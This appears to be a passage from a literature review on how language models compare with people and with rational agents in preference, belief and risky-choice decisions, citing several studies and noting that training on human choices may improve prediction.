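| Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) | More advanced or larger models respond more like people on questions of preference, and the most advanced large ones are often rational on questions of belief |

The results of Bini and colleagues suggest that as AI models get larger, they can become more human-like in one respect and more rational in another. An observer would therefore need to know what kind of decision the AI is making before choosing a planner model.

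Similar overall behaviour can also have different causes. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports that language models that learn from repeated outcomes resemble people in their average choices, but mainly because they give too much weight to the latest outcome. A model of human bias could match how often language models choose a risky option overall and still mispredict their choices after a particular win or loss. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) also finds systematic differences between language models and people in risky choices, and advises caution in substituting the models for human participants.

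Training on human decisions may help. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) cites a study by Binz and Schulz in which the internal representations of an early Llama model predicted people's risky choices poorly until the researchers trained the model further on such choices.
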